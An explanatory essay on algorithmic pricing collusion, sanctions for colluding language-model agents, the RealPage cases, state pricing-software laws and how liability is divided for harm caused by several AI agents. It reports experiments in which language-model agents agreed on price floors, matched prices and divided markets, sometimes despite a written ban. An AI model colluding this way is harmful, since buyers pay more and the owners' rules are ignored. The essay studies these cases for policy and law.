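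*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that sellers took about a million periods to learn to collude, which would be more than a century if prices changed every hour. Each seller had to learn 3,375 values, one for every price in every situation, and could update only one at a time.

The result also depends on how the sellers learn. A seller that charges 55 and updates only its estimate for 55 doesn't find out that 54 would have earned twice as much. If it also calculates what every other price would have earned against its rival's price, it sees the gain from undercutting. Frick notes that sellers with this counterfactual information learn much faster but typically end up at competitive prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that collusion can break down when sellers use policies from their training environment in the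 market, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Slow learning can also keep prices high. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that cannot remember past prices and so cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. With enough exploration, these sellers eventually reach the competitive equilibrium, but getting there can take so long that buyers would see little benefit.

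Frick tested whether a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, could learn to collude sooner. It uses neural networks, so one observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. After 50,000 periods, two sellers using it had captured on average about 30% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Frick then froze their policies, forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, and checked whether the cut was profitable. In 36% of these tests it was not, and the rival retaliated briefly before both prices climbed back.

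The retaliation is better evidence than the 36% figure that some of the sellers had learned to collude. A price cut can be unprofitable without any collusion. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, cuts were unprofitable in 41% of tests, and that share did not rise as prices did. Learning was slow, though. At one period per hour, 50,000 periods is nearly six years, and learning took about twice as long with four sellers.

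High prices also don't require retaliation. Frick mentions another algorithm that captured over 80% of the available gain in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, by charging high prices whatever its rival did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains that some economists would not call this collusion, because each seller is simply failing to compete. Buyers pay the high price either way, but a rival could more easily exploit a seller that never retaliates.

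There is less evidence from real markets. Frick describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took a couple of years. It is unclear whether the stations' software learned by trial and error in the way the simulations assume.

### Language models that already know the strategy

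The dispute over learning speed matters less for language models, because their training text already covers price wars. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote to the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

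When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed floor, because identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge identical prices, close to cost. Anthropic describes the agents as colluding but does not report how far above the wholesale price they settled, which would show how much the buyers lost.

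### Why nobody stands out as the cause

Suppose three sellers each charge 55, match any rival's price cut immediately, and otherwise leave their price alone. A seller that cuts to 54 gains no customers because the others follow at once, and its profit falls from 675 to about 674.7. A seller that raises its price loses its customers. Each seller's policy is therefore a sensible reply to the other two, and no seller needs to send a message.

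The same policies would also keep the price at 20 if it had started there. An investigator who read all three would find nothing that explains why buyers are paying 55. Price matching may look like good service, since many shops advertise it.

The usual counterfactuals give conflicting answers:

- **Remove one seller.** The other two still charge 55. Buyers gain nothing, so each seller's contribution to the harm is zero.
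- **Replace one seller with one that charges 10.** The others match it and buyers gain 3,037.5. Each seller is then responsible for the whole harm, and the three contributions sum to 9,112.5.
- **Use the Shapley value, with a seller that charges 10 as the replacement.** Each seller gets a third of the harm, or 1,012.5, whether it was the first to charge 55 or merely followed.

The methods for finding a decisive error in a team's log would not help much either, because no seller has made an obvious mistake. Frick's test of forcing a price cut and watching the response can reveal retaliation, but only if an investigator can run the sellers' policies. Even then, a quick matching cut could be punishment or ordinary competition.

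### Sanctions that follow a public rulebook

A planner can try to change the market without deciding which seller is to blame. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two language-model agents each made two products, and the researchers looked for market division, in which each firm concentrates on a different product. They used three models, in same-model and mixed pairs.

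The intervention is a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can move back through good behaviour. One program checks the firms' output for suspicious patterns. Another applies only the sanctions listed in the file and records each one in a permanent log. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

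The sanctions are meant to satisfy

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. If colluding earns an extra 100 and triggers a sanction half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 200. If detection takes several rounds, it also has to outweigh the profit that builds up in the meantime. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average.

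Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the graph with no governance and with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, using 90 runs for each. They graded each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion:

| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
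| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average grade for all six pairings of models. The ban made little difference overall, and the pairing of two GPT-5 Mini agents had a higher average grade with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The agents also received a notice about their status every round, so a version with notices but no fines would help show how much the fines themselves mattered.

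It is less clear how much buyers would benefit, because the grades measure how the firms divide production, not what buyers pay. The experiment is modelled on an earlier one in which two firms made a total of Q units and the price was 100 − Q/2. Each unit cost one firm 40 and the other 50. In the Cournot equilibrium, the firm with lower costs makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7, so the price is 63.3. The earlier agents often settled near 80 and 5 units. This split would count as severe collusion, but buyers would pay 57.5, which is less than in equilibrium.

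The outcome measure could also make the opposite error. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would be 70, the same as if each product had a single low-cost producer with no competition, but the grade would be 0. The detection program might catch this, because it also flags firms whose output stays too similar. The 16% drop in profit doesn't show whether buyers benefited, since fines also reduce the firms' payoffs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that enforceable penalties can change the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that they protect buyers.

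### What a platform could change

An online marketplace could make price cuts more profitable by changing which sellers its customers see. In the two-seller example, a seller that cuts its price to 54 gains 1,011.5 in the one round before its rival responds. If the marketplace showed customers only that seller for three rounds, whatever the rival then charged, the seller would gain about 3,035. A single round of retaliation would no longer deter the cut.

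Researchers have studied such rules. For example, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work on platform design with Q-learning sellers. But a platform would have to want lower prices, and one that takes a percentage of sales may earn more when prices are somewhat higher.

Hiding prices from competitors seems less promising. Buyers need to see the prices, and a seller that suddenly loses all its customers can guess that someone has undercut it.

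### The RealPage cases

Competition law applies whether or not a platform cooperates, but a violation usually depends on how sellers arrived at a price, not just on how high it is. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against price-fixing, is violated only if there is an agreement. Perkins Coie notes that it is often hard to bring a case when firms merely program their software to react to one another's prices.

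The main test has been RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Its critics argue that landlords who would otherwise compete gave it private data and let it coordinate their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. In a case against the landlord Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by licensing its software and sharing nonpublic data, and that they understood the likely effect. This theory does not require the landlords to have spoken to one another.

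Courts have not settled how to judge such arrangements. According to Davis Polk, some would treat them as unlawful in themselves, while others would apply the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against any benefits. An important question in the cases so far has been whether the software used competitors' information.

The largest RealPage cases have ended in settlements, so they do not resolve the question either. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The dismissal covers only the defendants that settled. Those defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who is right.

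RealPage also settled with the federal government, and a judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), the software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions. Data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge followed in July.

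It is easier to check whether these terms are met than whether a rent is too high, because a monitor can inspect the data without knowing what the competitive rent would be. But the terms restrict only one source of information, and the agents in Anthropic's game matched prices using a different one, a public board.

### State laws on shared pricing software

Several states have passed laws that make some of these cases easier to bring. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* for California and Connecticut, Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) for New York, and National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* for New Jersey.

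| Law | What a case has to prove | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | Two or more businesses use a pricing tool that draws on competitor data, and there is either an agreement to restrain trade or coercion to adopt the tool's price or terms | In force |
| Connecticut, HB 8002 | Someone used software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to set rents or occupancy levels | In force |
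| New York, section 340-b(2) | Someone facilitated an agreement among landlords not to compete, for example by licensing such software | In force |
| New York, section 340-b(3) | A landlord knowingly or recklessly set rents or lease terms on the advice of coordinating software | State attorney general temporarily barred from enforcing it |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | A landlord paid for a coordinating service, a provider helped landlords restrict competition, or someone took part in coordinated parallel pricing | Takes effect 1 July 2027 |

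California's law is the only one of these that applies across industries, but it still requires an agreement or coercion. It mainly helps plaintiffs at the start of a case. A&O Shearman explains that plaintiffs must present facts that make an agreement plausible, but need not rule out that each firm acted independently.

Connecticut goes further. Using the prohibited kind of software is itself a violation, so no one has to prove that landlords agreed on anything or that rents rose. Penalties can reach $1 million for a company, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The ban has exceptions, including for reports that publish only aggregated existing data without recommending future rents.

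On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing the state's rule for landlords, on free-speech grounds. The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The main problem was that the rule also covered software that uses only public data. The attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). The order does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

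New Jersey's law focuses mostly on nonpublic information, which may make it easier to defend. It also covers systems that use the same or a substantially similar algorithm to give several landlords recommendations, if doing so facilitates parallel pricing. The law could therefore apply to landlords whose agents run on the same language model, although no court has yet applied it to such a case.

None of these laws clearly covers Frick's sellers, which used separate programs, observed only market prices and never communicated. Extending the law to them would mean restricting how a seller may respond to a competitor's public price, and the same response can lower prices as well as keep them high. The behavior of the agents with a private channel in Anthropic's game is closer to ordinary price fixing, because they agreed on explicit price floors. A court would still have to decide whether an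 agreement between agents counts as one between their owners.

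## Who answers for harm caused by several agents together

Price-fixing law mostly requires proof of an agreement. When agents from different companies harm someone by accident, there is usually no agreement to prove, so the injured person has to rely on negligence and product liability law.

Suppose a property manager uses a coordinating agent from company X to look after an empty flat over the winter. That agent hires one from company Y to cut the heating bill and one from company Z to have a plumber drain the pipes. Y's agent turns the heating off, because the pipes are due to be drained. Z's agent finds a cheaper plumber for the following week and postpones the job, because pipes don't freeze in a heated flat. X's agent doesn't tell either of them about the other's change. The pipes freeze and burst, causing $100,000 of damage to the neighbour's flat below.

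Any one of the three agents could have prevented the flood by acting differently, so each has a marginal contribution equal to the whole loss, like the three contributors who were all needed for the prize. American courts generally divide damages by fault rather than by marginal contributions or Shapley values. Fault depends on how careful each party was as well as on what it caused.

### What current law settles

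California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount. It claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

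Srinivasan, in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. Under the bill's text, all three seem to lose it, as does the property manager. However, the text doesn't provide a way to divide the damages. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Y could argue that nobody would have expected another company's agent to leave water in the pipes, and that Z was more careless. The neighbour also still has to prove a case under existing law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the bill does not impose strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness.

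The EU AI Act assigns duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them in their work. X, Y and Z are providers of their own agents, and the manager deploys X's. It is less clear who deploys the other two, because no person chose them and the manager may not know they were involved. The Act regulates conduct and does not provide for compensation, so proving a breach would not by itself get the neighbour paid. The EU has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability, and AIhub reports that a proposed package of amendments has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027–2028.

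The EU's new Product Liability Directive would help the neighbour more. It covers AI products released from 9 December 2026 and doesn't require proof of carelessness. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its rule that businesses liable for the same damage are liable "jointly and severally", so the neighbour could collect the full sum from any of them. But the neighbour would first have to show that a product was defective, and all three agents may have worked as designed.

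Under the component-parts doctrine in American product law, the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. Y and Z would say that their agents were sound parts and that X was the assembler. X would reply that it never chose the parts, because its agent picked them while running. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed components. The neighbour could also compare X to an employer, who is liable for its employees' carelessness, but Y and Z look more like independent contractors.

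Suppose a jury gets past all this and assigns 20% of the fault to X, 50% to Y and 30% to Z, leaving the manager out. Y then turns out to be bankrupt. American states differ on what happens next:

| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays its own share | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Several liability, with Y's share reallocated in proportion to fault | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
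| Joint and several liability | up to $100,000 | up to $100,000 | $100,000 |

Many states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant above some share of the fault, often 50% or 51%. None of the three companies would reach a 51% threshold, and splitting a task among more companies makes it less likely that any of them will.

Joint liability protects the neighbour from Y's bankruptcy, but X and Z still have to divide the damages between them. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that tort law has long had tools for dividing liability but lacks a principled method for analysing the interaction that led to the harm. It suggests asking when the interaction departed from what the user had authorised. That question is hard to answer here because the manager wanted both a lower heating bill and drained pipes.

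For certain discrimination claims, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault. It creates no new joint liability, and it voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party. The liability section doesn't specify how to measure relative fault.

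### When jurors blame the software

Jurors may also assign part of the fault to the AI itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases with a victim, a user, a deployer and an AI system. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and had them divide the blame again. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, that participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

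In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Counting all of these as a problem assumes that the deployer should have taken on the AI's whole share. If everybody's share should instead have grown in proportion, the victim or user took on more than expected in 27% of responses, which is the safer estimate of the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. One worry is that jurors would invent fault so that a victim could collect from a rich company. When participants in an experiment learned of a rule with a fault threshold, they moved a party across it in 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. That is reassuring, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Joint liability wouldn't help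 victims who were assigned part of the AI's blame.

### Making each company pay for the whole harm

A regulator could avoid dividing the blame by basing every company's payment on the total harm. Suppose two companies' agents cause a joint harm of 4, and each company can take a precaution that costs 1 and cuts the harm by 1.5. Both should take it, since the total cost then falls from 4 to 3 (a harm of 1 plus two precautions). But if they split liability equally, the precaution saves each company only 0.75, so neither takes it. An unequal split can't get both to act either, because a company has to bear at least two-thirds of the harm before the precaution pays for itself, and two companies can't both bear two-thirds.

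Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this for teams that share what they produce. As Rasmusen (1987) states the theorem, no contract that pays out all of the team's output to its members can get them to choose efficient effort. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short argument. Let x be the output, aᵢ member i's effort, vᵢ the cost of that effort and sᵢ(x) the member's share. Effort is efficient when the last bit of it adds as much as it costs:

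∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

A self-interested member counts only its own share of the gain, and stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, so that each receives the whole of any extra output. But if the shares always add up to x, these rates must add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there is more than one member. This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and Border gives a separate proof for the rest.

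Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that payments to the members no longer have to equal output. Suppose two members can each add 1.5 to the output at a cost of 1. If the output reaches 3, each gets 1.5. If it is only 1.5, the outsider keeps all of it. A member who slacks while the other works therefore saves 1 but loses 1.5. The theorem also doesn't apply to the difference reward in the bar problem, because it paid out far less than the group produced.

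The arrangement can break down through renegotiation after a failure, because both members would rather share the 1.5 than give it up, as study notes on *Holmstrom (1999)* point out. The outsider also profits when the team fails, so it could pay one member 0.6 to slack, more than the 0.5 that member would earn by working, and keep the other 0.9.

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson applied similar reasoning to pollution that a regulator can measure only in total, such as runoff from many farms into one river. Her tax charges each polluter for the full damage from any increase in the total. For the two companies, this means that each pays for the whole harm. The table shows one company's costs, including its precaution:

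| Liability rule | Other company | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | does nothing | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Equal split | acts | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Full harm each | does nothing | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Full harm each | acts | 2.50 | 2.00 |

When each company pays for the full harm, both act. The remaining harm is 1 and each pays 1, so together they pay twice the harm. Segerson's tax can correct this by measuring pollution from a target level, which works like a fixed rebate. With a rebate of 0.5 each, the companies pay 1 in total and have the same reason to act. Holmstrom's theorem still holds, because the payments match the harm only when both act. If neither acted, they would pay 7 in total for a harm of 4.

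The rule is hard to defend as fair. If only one company takes the precaution, it pays 2.5 for harm it could have done nothing more to prevent. Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive, because a company worth less than 2 loses everything whether or not it takes the precaution, even if the other company does.

Companies that collude can also exploit the double payment. Together they save 2 for each unit reduction in measured harm, so they would wastefully spend 1.2 to prevent a harm of 1. They could also pay a victim 1.5 to keep quiet about a harm of 1. With ten companies, the total payment would be ten times the harm, and hiding the harm would save them that amount.

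Another difficulty is that the flood would have been prevented if just one of X, Y and Z had checked the others' plans. If each would have to pay $100,000 for the flood, each has reason to check only if it expects that the others won't.

Negligence law can give both companies an incentive to be careful without charging twice for the same harm, because a company that proves it was careful pays nothing. This works only if a court can find out what each company did.

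### Records and identities

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents, recording the instructions, the outputs, which agent acted and who developed it. Some of the technology already exists, including shared protocols for messages between agents. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in a programme it announced in February 2026. In the flood, a log would show what Y's agent had been told about the plumber and whether X's agent had received both changes of plan.

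The neighbour would then have evidence, but couldn't tell from a log alone who should have checked. Even with full records, the automated investigators tested on TraceElephant found the responsible step only about a third of the time. *Operational Agency* (2026) raises the more basic problem that an agent on a platform with thousands of others may pick up a harmful strategy from them, and the resulting harm may not trace back to any one person's choices.

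Srinivasan also asks legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. The neighbour would then at least know whom to sue first. But the rule might also lead companies to sell specialist agents and leave coordination to someone with fewer assets to lose.

### Choosing which systems need extra rules

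Keeping detailed logs for every small errand would be wasteful, so regulators need a way to decide where stricter rules apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution held a workshop in Paris that led to a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent systems. The foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, lists the main recommendations, which include standard agent IDs, tests of how agents behave together, automated containment, incident reporting, and the use of liability and insurance to encourage good behaviour.

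A threshold has to be based on something measurable, but the obvious measures, the number of agents and their capabilities, are poor guides to this kind of risk. A rule based on either would not have covered the flood, which involved three agents doing simple jobs.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several may operate under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Shared governance is easier to establish than the level of risk, and it helps identify who can act. If X's agent had found the other two on a marketplace, the marketplace's operator could have required them to share their plans. If it had found them on the open internet, nobody could have required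 this, and sorting systems this way does not give anyone that authority.

### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose building markets for AI agents deliberately, before agents spread through the existing economy without common rules. Agents would carry signed credentials, such as proof of past work, which regulators could revoke. A tamper-proof ledger would record the agents' actions. Automated overseers would watch for trouble, freeze suspicious transactions and send the hardest cases to people. Such an overseer might have detected that one agent was turning off the heating in a flat where another had just postponed draining the pipes, in time to prevent the flood.

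The plan depends on companies joining and staying. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how separate the agent market is from the wider economy. A company that trades outside the market avoids its checks and delays, while others share the risk. That is itself a social dilemma, and solving it would probably take a law against dealing with unregistered agents, which they mention as a possibility.

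They also want payments to pass back along a chain of agents according to how useful each agent's contribution was, which assumes someone can measure those contributions. They write that their infrastructure makes the question of liability tractable but does not solve it automatically.

### Treating the group as one agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes holding a coordinated group of agents collectively accountable for the harm it causes, much as a court can hold a company liable without dividing the blame among its employees.

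The idea draws on the work of the philosopher Christian List, who was interviewed about swarms of AI agents in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). List argues that a group counts as an agent only if it represents its environment, has goals and can act on the environment to pursue them. A crowd passing through a public space does not qualify, but a well-organised company can. List considers AI groups in this way because of the "responsibility gap", in which a harm can't be traced to any person. Corporate liability fills some of these gaps for companies.

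The three agents in the flood probably wouldn't qualify as a group agent. They had separate jobs and no shared picture of the flat, which is why the pipes burst. The consultancy teams that Shen and colleagues tested are better candidates, because their members worked towards one proposal within a fixed structure. But a team like that usually has a single owner whom a victim can already sue, so group agency seems least needed in the cases where it fits best.

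A liable group also needs something to lose. A court can take a company's assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar objection when Argentina's president proposed letting AI agents own and run corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports his objection that such an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

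*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps" and predicts that they would develop stable goals and respond rationally to liability. Even if they did, a company could put its riskiest agents into an A-corp with almost no money, and anyone those agents harmed would win a judgment that the A-corp couldn't pay. An article abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) adds that earlier non-human legal persons, from corporations to rivers, acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable person in that role.

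In a 2021 paper, List proposed the more practical condition that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or an arrangement is in place to transfer liability. In the flood, X's agent might have been allowed to hire only agents whose developers or insurers had already agreed to cover a share of any loss. The neighbour would then be paid without anyone proving which agent caused the flood, and insurers could charge more for agents that don't check one another's plans.
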